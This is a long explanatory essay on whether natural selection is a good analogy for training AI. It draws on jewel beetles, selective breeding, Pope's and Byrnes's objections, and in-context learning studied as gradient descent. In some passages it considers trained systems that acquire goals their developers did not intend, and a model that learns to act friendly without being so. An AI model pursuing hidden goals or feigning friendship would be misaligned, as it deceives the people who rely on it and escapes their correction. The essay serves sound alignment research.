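Contraception is the usual example, but writers disagree about what it shows. Robert Wright, quoted in Econlib (2010), argues that natural selection gave people a love of sex and then a love of the resulting children, without much need for a conscious drive to reproduce. He says this arrangement failed only when contraception arrived. Sotala replies that people limited their families long before that, including by infanticide and neglect. Foragers have smaller families than farmers because children are more of a burden to foragers and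 are useful workers on farms. He argues that people have always weighed having children against other things, and that modern contraception made it easier to act on their decisions.

Many people do want children. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with another thought experiment, in which a safe treatment replaces all the DNA in a child's cells with different molecular machinery that prevents every illness. They expect that most parents would eventually accept the treatment, which would mean that parents care about their children and not about their genes.

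*The Evolution Argument Sucks* objects that this mixes up two meanings of "gene", a stretch of DNA and a unit of heredity. Natural selection works on units of heredity, whatever they are made of. An animal that packed ten copies of its genome into every cell would have more DNA but no more descendants. The thought experiment would work as intended if the treated children couldn't pass on their parents' traits, but if they could, the parents would have given up nothing that selection favours.

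The second premise is therefore true in a moderate form. People want many things that used to correlate with fitness, including children, but they do not try to maximise fitness itself. A commenter on the same post pointed out that humans are far better than chance at producing babies, though they fall far short of what they could achieve.

### Executing adaptations

The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides explained this pattern by describing organisms as "adaptation-executers" rather than "fitness-maximizers". An adaptation is a trait that spread because it helped ancestors to reproduce. Organisms do what their adaptations make them do, whether or not this still helps them reproduce. According to a commenter on Soares's post, biologists before the 1980s often modelled animals as if they maximised fitness, but few believed that an animal's brain calculated fitness. Cosmides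 and Tooby replaced this simplification with specialised adaptations that respond to food, mates, offspring and relatives.

Yudkowsky popularised the idea among AI safety researchers in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*, using taste buds as his example. They exist because, over thousands of generations, people who liked sugar had more surviving children. A taste bud is a molecular sensor connected to a system that makes people want more of what they have just eaten. It contains no trace of its evolutionary "purpose", and it works the same way when the environment changes. In another essay, on Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky imagines creatures that care only about fitness. They would eat because they had worked out that food was necessary for reproduction, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets became harmful.

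Executing an adaptation may or may not involve search. Beavers plug holes in response to the sound of running water, and *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* mentions experiments in which they ignored visible leaks that researchers had made silent. This looks like a heuristic that links a sound to a response. A person acting on an evolved craving for chocolate is also executing an adaptation, but may search for a way to satisfy it, for example by comparing the distances and opening times of two shops. We therefore cannot tell whether an organism is searching just from the fact that it pursues something other than fitness.

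### Beetles that court beer bottles

The Australian jewel beetle *Julodimorpha bakewelli* shows how far an animal can go wrong without any planning. It is golden-brown and about 4 cm long. The females are large and cannot fly, so the males fly a metre or two above the ground looking for them. In September 1981, the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz saw males in Dongara, Western Australia, trying to mate with "stubbies" (squat 375 ml beer bottles), according to Australian Geographic's *Australia's beer-loving jewel beetle*.

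In *Beetles on the Bottle*, Gwynne and Rentz (1983) reported placing four short beer bottles on open ground where passing male beetles could see them. Two attracted beetles within 30 minutes, and six males mounted the bottles in all. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) quotes their observation that the beetles "did not leave unless displaced by us". One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals. Rentz later told Live Science that ants had been dragging beetles off the bottles, and that pieces of many beetles lay around the more attractive bottles.

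Gwynne and Rentz suggested that the males were responding to the colour of the glass and to light reflecting off its small bumps. If males fly until they see something large, brown and shiny, then land and mount it, that would be enough to explain the behaviour. In a landscape without litter, a male that does this will usually find a female. Six beetles are too few to show which feature mattered most, or whether a male would choose a bottle over a real female.

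A supernormal stimulus exaggerates a natural cue and produces a stronger response than the real thing. The ethologist Niko Tinbergen described oystercatchers that tried to sit on a giant model egg instead of their own. Yudkowsky puts ice cream in the same category because it contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could eat.

The beetles fit the definition of misgeneralisation. They competently find, land on and hold on to an object in conditions their ancestors never met, but this does nothing for their fitness. A few fixed responses can explain all of this behaviour, so misgeneralisation alone is not evidence of a learned optimiser. The agent that goes to red objects in the maze example may also be doing so without planning.

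This weakens the step from "the system does something other than its training objective" to "the system wants something else". People who buy contraceptives clearly do want something else, since they will try another shop if the first is closed. The beetles and beavers give no sign of this flexibility. Examples of both kinds often appear together in the argument from evolution, but the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares describe comes from systems that find new ways to get what they want. They expect this flexibility to come later, and think a superintelligence would probably pass through a stage with many shallow drives and inherit a messy set of goals from it. This is a further claim about how heuristics turn into goals.

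### Does gradient descent resemble natural selection closely enough?

Most critics concentrate on the third premise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a response to the book, Mechanize founders Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that natural selection influences behaviour only very bluntly. It can change the genome, but the genome contains nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent directly adjusts all the parameters that produce a network's behaviour. They compare evolution to training a program that then trains a network. It would be no surprise if such a network had quirks that the original objective did not predict, but this would be little evidence of how a network that developers train directly would behave.

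Barnett and his co-authors, like Byrnes, prefer to compare gradient descent with learning in the brain. Someone who grows up in a culture where everybody condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so in this case "you do get what you train for". S.K., a commenter on LessWrong, answered that the same reasoning fails for extramarital sex, which people have often had in societies that taught them it was wrong. Both examples seem sound. Upbringing may predict what people approve of better than what they do when tempted, and we would want to predict both for an AI system.

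Pope (2023) raises a different objection in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The argument from evolution treats humans as a system that was trained in the ancestral environment and then released into another. Pope argues that because people learn throughout their lives, somebody born in the Stone Age and somebody born today learned from different experiences, so he counts them as two separate training runs. A modern person likes ice cream partly because they have eaten it and enjoyed it. Growing up in the modern world is more like training a new copy of a network on new data than like giving an old network unfamiliar inputs.

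The objection is stronger for what people learn than for what they inherit. Natural selection shaped the human response to sugar in one environment, and that response now operates in another. The jewel beetles are an even clearer case if the males inherit their response to large, shiny, brown things rather than learn it, as seems likely. So for inherited heuristics, evolution does provide examples of a finished system meeting conditions that nothing prepared it for.

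Pope has also pointed out that there was no ice cream in the ancestral environment, so selection could not act against a taste for it. According to a summary of the debate, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* contrasts this with AI developers, who can penalise unwanted behaviour when they see it. This gives developers an advantage, but only in situations they can foresee or reproduce. If someone had bred jewel beetles among beer bottles and removed every male that mounted one, their descendants might still have mounted plastic jugs of the same colour.

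*The Evolution Argument Sucks* uses the difference between genomes and parameters to argue that evolution may have had no way to give humans a highly abstract goal. A genome would have to guarantee that an adult has the goal whatever happens during childhood, and perhaps no genome of a reasonable size could do that. If so, evolution's failure is very weak evidence about whether developers can give an AI such a goal by adjusting its parameters. It would be better evidence if developers tried to set an AI's goals by choosing only its architecture and a few training settings, but nobody does that.

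### Dogs, hens and people

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing training to the breeding of domestic animals instead of to wild evolution. Breeders and AI developers both choose the environment and decide what to reward, which nobody did for early humans. Dogs are the encouraging example, since many breeds hardly ever attack people without provocation. Compared with wolves, they have smaller adrenal glands and less of the stress hormone cortisol, and they strongly release oxytocin, a hormone involved in bonding, when they see human faces.

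The post acknowledges limits to this comparison. A superintelligent dog might build a paradise for dogs and replace today's humans with ideal owners. Gradient descent is also far more precise than breeding, which relies on useful variation arising by chance.

| Process | What it changes | What determines which behaviour it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genome | Surroundings, which change over time |
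| Selective breeding | Genome | Breeder |
| Learning in a human brain | Connections between neurons | Largely the reward system a person was born with |
| Gradient descent | All the network's parameters | Developers |

The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* points out that breeding also goes wrong. When breeders selected the hens that laid the most eggs in each coop, they got aggressive hens that stopped their neighbours from laying. When researchers selected insects for small populations, the insects ate one another's larvae instead of having fewer young. The optimist answers that these results surprise only people who have not thought carefully about what they are selecting for. Selecting the hens that laid the most in a shared coop partly meant selecting hens that bullied the others.

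The optimist then argues that AI developers can avoid this problem by giving much more detailed feedback. Evolution's only feedback is which genes became more common, whereas a language model learns from billions of examples of which word should come next. So many examples leave much less room for a strange drive that happens to get the right results. The pessimist replies that developers go on to use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. Rewarding a good final result leaves more room for different ways of getting it than a complete example does, so the optimist's argument is stronger for the first stage of training than for reinforcement learning.

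### Yudkowsky and Soares accept the difference

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that selecting genomes is very different from adjusting parameters, but think this makes the outlook worse. The human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so natural selection strongly favours simple solutions. Our ancestors benefited from seeming like good friends, and a simple way to achieve this was through genes that made them really care about their friends. The genome had no room for complete instructions on when faking friendship would help. A network trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it could learn to talk like a friend without becoming one, just as it can predict a drunk person's speech without being drunk.

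This is a reasonable worry about AI, but it changes the argument. The original argument was that training should give results like evolution's because the two processes are similar, whereas this one is that training should give worse results because they differ. If they differ enough that training would not produce friendship, they also differ enough to cast doubt on other predictions from the human case, including that trained systems will have strong drives of their own. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend care with biological analogies.

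Their account of storage also bears on whether networks search or rely on heuristics. Their "wild guess" is that Llama 3.1 405B, a language model from 2024, consists mostly of a huge collection of fairly shallow memorised patterns that overlap and work together, along with some deeper structures. That would be much closer to distributed heuristics than to a learned optimiser with a single objective. In August 2025, they added that newer models already seemed less shallow.

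### What is left of the argument

Almost everyone in this debate accepts the weakest conclusion, that selecting for X need not produce something that wants X. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts it. Byrnes also accepts it, and in an answer to CuriousApe11 (2023), in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, he called evolution a "perfectly fine example" of the point that a system trained on some reward need not aim to maximise that reward, or even know what it is.

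This conclusion hardly depends on evolution, since the red-door maze supports it without any biology. Evolution adds a real case, which makes the possibility of a large difference harder to dismiss, but it does not indicate how likely one is under gradient descent.

The book's conclusion also requires showing that the goals of a trained system are almost impossible to predict. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream. Aliens who understood human evolution might work out that people would like fat, sugar and salt, and then guess that our favourite treat would be bear fat with honey and salt flakes. They would not have thought of something frozen. *And it was surprisingly good*, a post that tests the example, suggests that the mixture may be a better guess than it sounds.

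The aliens would have been wrong about the specific foods people like but right about what is in them. The optimist in *The Standard Analogy* thinks they could also have predicted that people with advanced technology would care about sex, sugar and fun and not about the frequency of their genes. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar objection, that people like ice cream but not jet fuel. How reassuring this is depends on how precise a prediction has to be. Knowing that people will want something sweet is enough to open a café, but a prediction that rough might not be enough for somebody about to give a great deal of power to an AI system whose goals are only roughly what they intended.

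There is also now plenty of direct evidence about how trained networks behave in new conditions. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* compares relying on evolution to estimating the casualties of a particular war from the average of all past wars. That might be sensible before the war starts, but once reports arrive from the front, even poor ones are better evidence than the average.

### Will AI capabilities jump as human culture did?

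The "sharp left turn", a forecast that AI abilities will suddenly outrun the training process, is also based on human evolution, but it is a separate argument. An AI's abilities could improve suddenly or slowly whether or not it has the goals its developers wanted.

Pope argues that brains improved gradually and that the human jump came when culture began to preserve what people learned. In most animals, nearly everything an individual learns is lost at death, and only small changes in the genome carry over. If a brain updates itself twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years, each person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution takes to make one. If an update in the brain is worth at least as much as one in the genome, and culture preserves just one ten-thousandth of what a generation learns, culture still accumulates knowledge about 100,000 times faster than evolution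 does.

Pope writes that for the same thing to happen in AI, developers would have to build an inner learning process whose objective did not include what they wanted, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run without supervision. He considers this a terrible way to build a capable AI, let alone a safe one. In one training method that researchers have tried, an inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as the outer loop, and later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop. Developers already use most of their computation on a single large training run, so there is no billionfold waste of computation for an AI to recover.

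Pope did not rule out rapid progress by other routes. AI systems could speed up AI research, as they increasingly do now, or seek out training data for new skills. He expected both to be less abrupt than the human jump, and thought researchers could study them in existing systems without comparing them to evolution.

One commenter on *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* put less weight on the transfer of knowledge between generations. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, without being given any new data. AlphaZero also kept improving for as long as it played against itself. The commenter thought the language models of the time had no comparable way of improving their own parameters indefinitely. If a new kind of model had one, its abilities might grow quickly for a reason that Pope's calculation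 leaves out.

Models that reason at length in writing before they answer have revived the comparison with evolution. Developers often train them by rewarding the final answer, so a model may write many thousands of words for each reward. As it writes, it can try a method, notice a mistake and switch to a better method without any change to its parameters, much as a person learns during their life without any change to their genome. This inner process takes far more steps than the outer one, and the reward may put little direct pressure on the intermediate steps. On the face of it, this comes close to Pope's conditions.

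The resemblance is partial. Evolution cannot copy an animal's experiences into the genes of its young, but gradient descent can strengthen the particular written steps that led to a good answer. A model also begins every problem with what it has learned from human writing, including a great deal about what people value, while a baby begins with none of its parents' knowledge. The scale differs too, since even a million written steps per reward would be about a thousandth of the 1.2 billion updates in Pope's estimate.

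The closest parallel is that both models and animals can lose what they learn. A model that solves a hard problem and keeps no record of how it did so is like an animal that dies without passing on what it knows. If models saved their useful conclusions and built on them in later problems, they would have something like a culture, and their abilities might grow faster. Developers already train some models on text that earlier models wrote, so part of this inheritance exists. How much faster progress could become depends on how much useful reasoning is still being lost, which researchers can measure in the models.

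## Learning within a lifetime, and learning inside a trained network

A language model learns during training and then again in context, from examples in its input. Researchers disagree about which biological process each kind of learning corresponds to.

### The genome as program code

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares the genome to program code and learning within a lifetime to training. Engineers take the role of evolution but, unlike evolution, can think about what they are designing.

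Byrnes argues that people have always copied nature this way. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds, but they did not build thousands of random aircraft and breed from the ones that flew best. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms themselves.

His general reason for this is that automatic search is the best way to design something that takes little compute to run and is extremely complicated. An image classifier, for example, runs in a fraction of a second and has to capture a great many details about what trucks look like. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may need weeks on a supercomputer but rests on a few simple principles. If testing one candidate algorithm took a month, ten years of tests in sequence would give only 120 results, far too few to design a complicated algorithm from scratch.

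Byrnes expects the same problem of unintended goals to appear within a single lifetime, between the part of the brain that calculates rewards and the part that learns from them, so the mapping does not make AI safe.

### Do language models meet the three conditions?

According to Byrnes, the evolution comparison works as a forecast of human-level AI only if three things are true:

1. An outer process finds an inner algorithm.
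2. The outer process does most of the design.
3. The inner algorithm is the intelligent system, and runs alone.

He predicted that human-level AI would not meet all three. Today's language models clearly meet the first, since gradient descent searches for their parameters.

The second is true of some parts of a language model and false of others. People invented gradient descent and the transformer, the network design behind most language models, but training produced nearly everything the finished network does. Byrnes's example of an outer process doing the design is a network that recognises a tench, a kind of fish. He could follow every multiplication from the pixels to the answer and still have no idea why it worked. Nobody designed a language model's ability to learn from examples in its input either. Byrnes added a note to his post admitting that GPT-3 is a learning algorithm in this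 sense, though he doubted it was the right kind to produce human-level AI by itself.

Language models also usually meet the third condition's requirement about running alone, because their parameters stay fixed while they answer. The main dispute in 2021 was whether a model with fixed parameters is intelligent enough. Byrnes thought such a network could combine ideas it already had but could not develop a long series of new ideas that build on one another. Someone who sees a banana hat for the first time understands it immediately by combining what they know about bananas and hats. Learning linear algebra takes longer because each idea depends on the one before, and he thought this was impossible without changing the connections in the brain.

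A commenter named Rohin replied that an AI could learn linear algebra by writing to an external memory. Byrnes was not convinced. He argued that an experienced bicycle mechanic has thousands of connected pieces of knowledge that come to mind when needed, whereas a pile of notes becomes harder to use as it grows.

### Which of the 2021 expectations have held?

Byrnes was largely right that people would design the main learning algorithms. Gradient descent and transformers are still standard, though AI systems now write much of the code around them. He also expected new algorithms to improve on transformers. Researchers have modified transformers in many ways but have not replaced them.

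Byrnes's expectations about fixed parameters have been less accurate. He wrote that if a later version of GPT led to human-level AI, it would probably do so by updating its parameters as it worked. Developers still mostly update models between releases, which is closer to Rohin's forecast of repeated cycles of training and use. Byrnes also had a "strong hunch" that an AI would not help much with alignment research unless it could add to its own structured knowledge. Models now carry out long programming and research projects with fixed parameters, by reasoning in writing and keeping notes. This supports Rohin's point about external memory, although it does not show that notes work as well as knowledge stored in the parameters.

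Byrnes also argued that a network that had to invent its own way of sorting a list could be many orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary sorting program. It would have to build its method out of the operations its designers had provided, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers. One commenter expected the slowdown to be well under a factor of ten for almost any useful algorithm. Today's models can often avoid the problem by writing a sorting program and running it.

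So language models fit the evolution comparison better than Byrnes expected, except that they start with knowledge a newborn baby lacks. Byrnes knew of no precedent in nature for an algorithm that starts with so much knowledge and can then extend it indefinitely by itself. He called the possibility of such an algorithm the weakest link in his case against the evolution comparison.

### A network that learns after its parameters are frozen

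Some of the clearest experiments on learning inside a trained network use a two-machine version of Demski's slot-machine problem, in which a gambler learns by playing which machine pays better. Psychologists and computer scientists call this a bandit problem.

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, trained small recurrent networks on these problems. On each trial, the network received its last choice, the reward from that choice and the trial number, then chose a machine. Each game lasted 100 trials with fixed payout rates, after which the researchers cleared the network's memory of the game and picked new rates at random. Reinforcement learning adjusted the network's parameters to increase the total reward over 20,000 of these games.

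The researchers then froze the parameters and gave the networks 300 new games. The networks still tried both machines and gradually settled on the better one. Since the parameters could not change, this learning must have happened in the networks' activity, the numbers they carry from one step to the next. When the researchers trained networks without giving them the rewards as input, those networks did no better than chance.

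Wang and colleagues measured performance by regret, the expected reward lost by choosing the worse machine. If the machines pay out 75% and 25% of the time, each choice of the worse one adds 0.5 to the regret. The networks' regret was lower than that of two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but higher than that of Gittins indices, the best possible method for this problem. These results average the best 5 of 100 training set-ups, so they show what this kind of training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves.

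Networks can also learn methods that suit a particular family of problems. In another experiment, the two payout rates always added up to 100%, so a loss on one machine suggested that the other was better. Networks trained on these games found the better machine faster. General-purpose bandit algorithms do not use this connection unless somebody designs them to.

### Does the brain work like this?

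Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the same thing happens in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and decisions. The standard theory of learning from reward centres on dopamine, a chemical messenger. A burst of dopamine signals that a reward was better than expected, and this strengthens the connections that led to the reward. Puzzlingly, prefrontal neurons also seem to track rewards and calculate the value of each choice, as if the brain had two systems for the same job.

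Their solution was that one system trains the other. They made three assumptions:

- The prefrontal cortex and the regions connected to it form a recurrent network.
- Dopamine slowly adjusts the connections in this network.
- Animals face a series of related tasks rather than a single task.

The slot-machine experiments meet all of these conditions. Over many tasks, dopamine would produce a network that can learn a new task quickly through its activity alone.

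They tested the idea by training an artificial network on tasks from earlier experiments. In one, monkeys looked at one of two targets to get juice, and the chance of juice from each target changed occasionally. The monkeys divided their choices roughly in proportion to what each target had yielded. The network did the same with its parameters frozen. Some of its units tracked the previous choice, the previous reward and the current value of the options, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex did.

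Another experiment had shown that people learn faster from each result when payout rates are changing than when they are stable, which makes sense because old results are of little use for predicting a machine that has since changed. The frozen network adjusted its speed of learning in the same way, and about 37% of its units tracked how changeable the task was. Its learning rate within a task was also orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 the researchers had used to train it, so the method it learned was very different from the one used to train it.

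The similarities are encouraging, but they are not strong evidence that the brain learned its method this way. Any system that does well on the juice task has to keep track of recent choices and rewards, so we would expect to find this information in a monkey, a network or a hand-written program. Wang and colleagues also aimed to reproduce the general pattern of the results rather than fit the data closely.

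### Would any policy that remembers the past count?

Some AI safety researchers saw these experiments as evidence that learned optimisers appear easily. Others objected that the result was unsurprising. When the payout rates are hidden, a good policy has to depend on what has happened so far. Even a very simple policy of this kind will appear to learn after its parameters are frozen.

A player following the rule "stay with a machine after a win and switch after a loss" needs to remember only the last choice and its result, and does no search. If the two machines pay out on 75% and 25% of plays, the player leaves the better machine after a quarter of plays on it and the worse one after three quarters. The player therefore chooses the better machine about three quarters of the time, compared with half for random choice. Someone watching might reasonably say that the player had learned which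 machine was better.

The networks were doing something more sophisticated than following this rule, because they settled on one machine, which the rule never does. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that this kind of training approximates the best possible policy if the network is flexible enough and training finds the best parameters. In the slot-machine task, the best policy depends on how often each machine has won and lost.

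Even so, a network could use those counts in two ways. It might estimate each machine's value and pick the higher one, which would be a search with two options, or it might have learned a rule that maps the counts directly to a choice. Both methods could produce exactly the same behaviour. The experiments show that training can produce a learner, but whether that learner searches depends on how it makes each choice.

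### How one attention layer can take a step of gradient descent

In transformers, researchers have studied the learning method more directly. A transformer represents each piece of its input, called a token, as a list of numbers and passes these lists through a series of layers. An attention layer lets each token collect information from earlier ones. It computes a "query" from the current token and a "key" and a "value" from each earlier one. Multiplying the query by a key gives a weight, and the layer adds up the values in proportion to their weights. Standard attention first applies the softmax function to make the weights positive and sum to 1, while linear attention skips this step.

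Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that a linear attention layer can do the same calculation as one step of gradient descent. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) extended this result to networks that predict the next item in a sequence in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*.

For example, suppose the sequence so far is 1, 2, 4, and each number is w times the one before. We can see that w is 2 and the next number is 8. Gradient descent would start with a guess, say w = 0, and measure the error on the two steps it has seen:

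L(w) = ½(2 − 1w)² + ½(4 − 2w)²

At w = 0, the slope of L is −(2×1 + 4×2) = −10. With a step size of 0.1, the new w is 0 − 0.1×(−10) = 1, so the prediction for the number after 4 is 1 × 4 = 4. This is still too low but much better than the first prediction of 0.

A linear attention layer can get the same answer without calculating w. The current number, 4, is the query. Each earlier number is a key, and the number after it is that key's value.

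| Earlier step | Key | Value | Key × query | Key × query × value × 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 2 → 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 3.2 |
| Total | | | | 4.0 |

The two methods give the same result because they multiply the same numbers in a different order. Gradient descent first combines the keys and values into w, then multiplies by the query. Attention first multiplies each key by the query, then adds up the results. If the starting guess is not zero, each value is replaced by the error of that guess, for example 2 − w for the first step. With lists of numbers instead of single numbers, w becomes a table, but the argument is the same.

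More steps of gradient descent would give predictions of 6, 7 and 7.5, getting closer to 8. Stacking identical attention layers does not quite reproduce this, because each token can attend only to the tokens before it. Von Oswald and colleagues found a better construction, in which the earlier layers rescale the query before a single step. Here the ideal scaling divides the query by 1² + 2² = 5, which turns 4 into 0.8. A step of size 1 then gives 1×2×0.8 + 2×4×0.8 = 8, the correct answer. Each extra layer brings the scaling closer to the ideal.

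### Does training find this solution?

A construction shows only what a network could do, so von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to find out what training produces. They used sequences of lists of numbers, with a new random rule for each sequence so that memorising one rule would not help. When they gave a single linear layer the numbers already arranged in pairs, training produced almost exactly the one-step solution, matching both its predictions and the structure of its parameters.

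Standard transformers received the numbers one at a time, so they first had to connect each number with the one before it. Probes showed that the first layer learned to do this. As the sequence got longer, the error of seven-layer transformers fell in almost the same way as that of seven steps of the constructed algorithm. Probes also predicted the next item better from later layers, which is consistent with gradual improvement.

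The evidence for the larger networks is weaker than for the single layer, because two good methods for the same problem can make similar errors. The tasks also suited this solution, and the researchers wrote that more work was needed to learn what happens outside their controlled setting. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proved that a simple one-layer transformer learns through training to perform one step of gradient descent if the first token in each sequence meets a mathematical condition. Recovering the true pattern in the data requires a stronger condition.

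Both papers by von Oswald and his colleagues call these networks mesa-optimisers. The term is reasonable for a network that improves a temporary model over several layers, since gradient descent itself counts as an optimiser. A single layer is a borderline case, because it applies a fixed formula once and compares no alternatives. In either case, the objective is to predict the next item accurately, which does not involve choosing actions or planning to change anything in the world. These results are therefore only weak evidence about the learned optimisers that worry safety researchers.

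### Several mechanisms behind in-context learning

The 2022 paper warned that gradient descent might be only one of many ways in which transformers learn from their input. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) supports this. It studied a task in which a network sees labelled points and has to label a new one, and found that networks with standard softmax attention learn a different form of gradient descent from those with linear attention. The softmax form gives more weight to examples near the new point, and takes a smaller step when there are many of them. This made softmax attention more accurate on difficult versions of the task.

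*Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) looks at sequences in which the network has to work out which earlier tokens matter. For example, the next token might usually depend on the last token in one sequence and on the token before that in another. Suppose the next token was 60% likely based on the last token and 20% likely based on the one before. The last token then gets 0.6 ÷ (0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of the credit and the other gets 25%. Adding up the credit over the whole sequence shows which position to rely on.

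They proved that a three-layer transformer can use these totals to take one step of mirror descent, a method related to gradient descent and suited to quantities that must add up to 1. Transformers that they trained from scratch made similar predictions and had similar attention patterns. During training, the network stored the probabilities linking one token to the next in its parameters. It then inferred in context, from each new sequence, which positions mattered.

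Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found bigger differences. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the chance of each symbol depended only on the one before it. Every training sequence came from one of K sets of probabilities. In one set, for example, A might usually lead to C, and in another to F.

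When K was small, the network memorised all the sets and used the sequence to identify the current one. When K was large, it learned a method that also worked on new sets. To predict what comes after A, it found the earlier As in the sequence and checked what had followed them. Researchers call the circuit that does this an induction head. For some values of K in between, the network first learned the general method, then switched to memorisation as training continued. The other two of the four strategies were cruder and relied on how common each symbol was overall.

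Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits by replacing the signal along each connection with its average value and measuring how much the predictions changed. The memorising network built up a summary of the whole sequence and used it to adjust what its later layers did, while the general method used an induction head. Someone who saw only the predictions on familiar sequences might not notice the difference.

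Neither mechanism needs to generate and compare plans. An induction head looks things up, and the memorising circuit recognises a situation and applies the stored probabilities that fit it, which is close to switching between heuristics. A large language model has many more layers and far more varied training data than these small networks, so it may well use several of these mechanisms and others not yet identified. "In-context learning" refers to an ability, which can come from gradient descent in one network and a lookup in another.

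### Evolving networks that learn

None of these experiments includes evolution as a separate process. Midler and Vazquez added it in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a 2026 preprint published with reviews in eLife. In each generation, they briefly trained a population of networks with gradient descent and selected those that did best afterwards. The next generation inherited the parents' parameters from before this training, with some random changes. As in most biological inheritance, what a network learned therefore affected how many descendants it had but did not pass to them directly.

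One task was to balance a pole on a moving platform. Evolution alone and gradient descent alone both produced networks that kept the pole up for the maximum of 1,000 steps. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept it up for only about 5 steps, no better than untrained ones. But in the same situations, these networks made the same moves as the successful ones more often than chance would predict.

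The other task was to learn the attributes of items such as plants and animals. Again, selection did not improve the networks' performance before training, but it made them learn much faster. Networks that had not evolved needed an average of 1,597 passes through the data to reach the required standard, while those that had evolved for 4,000 generations needed 148.

The reviewers of *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* raised serious objections, which were published with the paper. One thought it implausible that a parent would pass on every parameter of its network, which is far more than a genome encodes about a brain. The same reviewer asked for a comparison with networks given short bursts of training and random changes but no selection. Without that comparison, we cannot tell how much of the effect comes from selection. The reviewer also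 pointed out that these networks evolved for one task at a time, whereas evolution prepares animals for many.

The other reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery. Researchers had already used evolution to find starting parameters that learn quickly, and the basic idea is much older. Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* had shown in simulations that organisms that learn can evolve much faster than those that don't, even though they don't pass on what they have learned. The reviewer also suspected that the results depended heavily on settings such as the amount of training in each generation, and suggested a simpler explanation for the faster learning. Evolution may have pushed the network's representations of all the items far apart, which would make the items easier to distinguish later. The eLife editors called the study "useful" but its evidence "incomplete".

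The study therefore illustrates well how evolution could prepare a brain to learn, but it is weak evidence that evolution did so in this way. Its method is also not much like how developers make language models, since they do not usually evolve starting parameters over thousands of generations.

### Which comparison fits which part of a language model?

| Part of a language model | Closest counterpart in biology | Main difference |
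|---|---|---|
| Code for the network and its training | Genome | Engineers design the code with a purpose in mind |
| Training, which changes the parameters | Learning that changes connections in the brain | Training usually stops before people use the model |
| In-context learning | Fast learning through brain activity | The model can keep a very long text in view |
| Saved notes | Written records | The model may depend on them for anything it learns after training |

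In this table, both kinds of learning correspond to something that happens within one person's life. This is possible under the theory of the prefrontal cortex, in which slow changes to connections produce a fast learner inside the same brain. If the theory is right, explaining how one learning process can create another does not require the comparison with evolution.

The comparison with evolution is still useful for in-context learning in one respect, because nobody designed how the inner learning works in either case. But training can put knowledge directly into the parameters. Gibson and colleagues found that a network that can memorise all the possibilities may never develop a general way of learning, or may develop one and lose it.

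The lifetime comparison suggests predicting a model's goals mainly from what training rewarded and in which situations. Shard theory starts from this idea and explains human values as the product of rewards during a person's life. The comparison with fast learning in the brain suggests that a model's behaviour could also change during a long task because of what it has read and written, even though its parameters stay the same. Developers who tested a model only at the start of a conversation could miss this change.

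## Why training might produce search, and why it might produce heuristics

Both search and heuristics can improve a network's score, so gradient descent could produce either. Which one a network learns depends on the task, the design of the network and how much computation it can use.

Hubinger and colleagues point out that tic-tac-toe doesn't require search, because a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess seems different, since the best chess programs of 2019 combined learned heuristics with a hand-written search. Hubinger and colleagues suspected that a network without a hand-written search would have to learn something like a search of its own.

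### The compression argument

The best-known reason to expect learned optimisers is the compression argument, which also comes from Hubinger and colleagues. Its first premise is that hard tasks need complex behaviour. A good chess player, for example, has to find good moves in far more positions than any list could hold. The second premise is that training favours simple networks over complicated ones that perform equally well. The third is that a search procedure with an objective is a short description of complex behaviour, because it contains a method for finding moves instead of a list of them. If all three premises are true, training on hard tasks will tend to produce learned optimisers.

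Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the last premise with a maze. Suppose a program has to get through one particular maze where every junction on the route offers two ways to go. Recording the correct turns takes one bit per junction, or 10,000 bits for a route with 10,000 junctions. A program that can search any maze for a route might take 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, however large the maze is. Training that favoured short programs would pick the search program, even if the training only ever used this one maze. If the route had only 1,000 junctions, the list of turns would be shorter than the search program.

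A search can only save space if the task has some structure. If someone labelled photographs at random, a network would have to memorise each label.

### Varied tasks favour search

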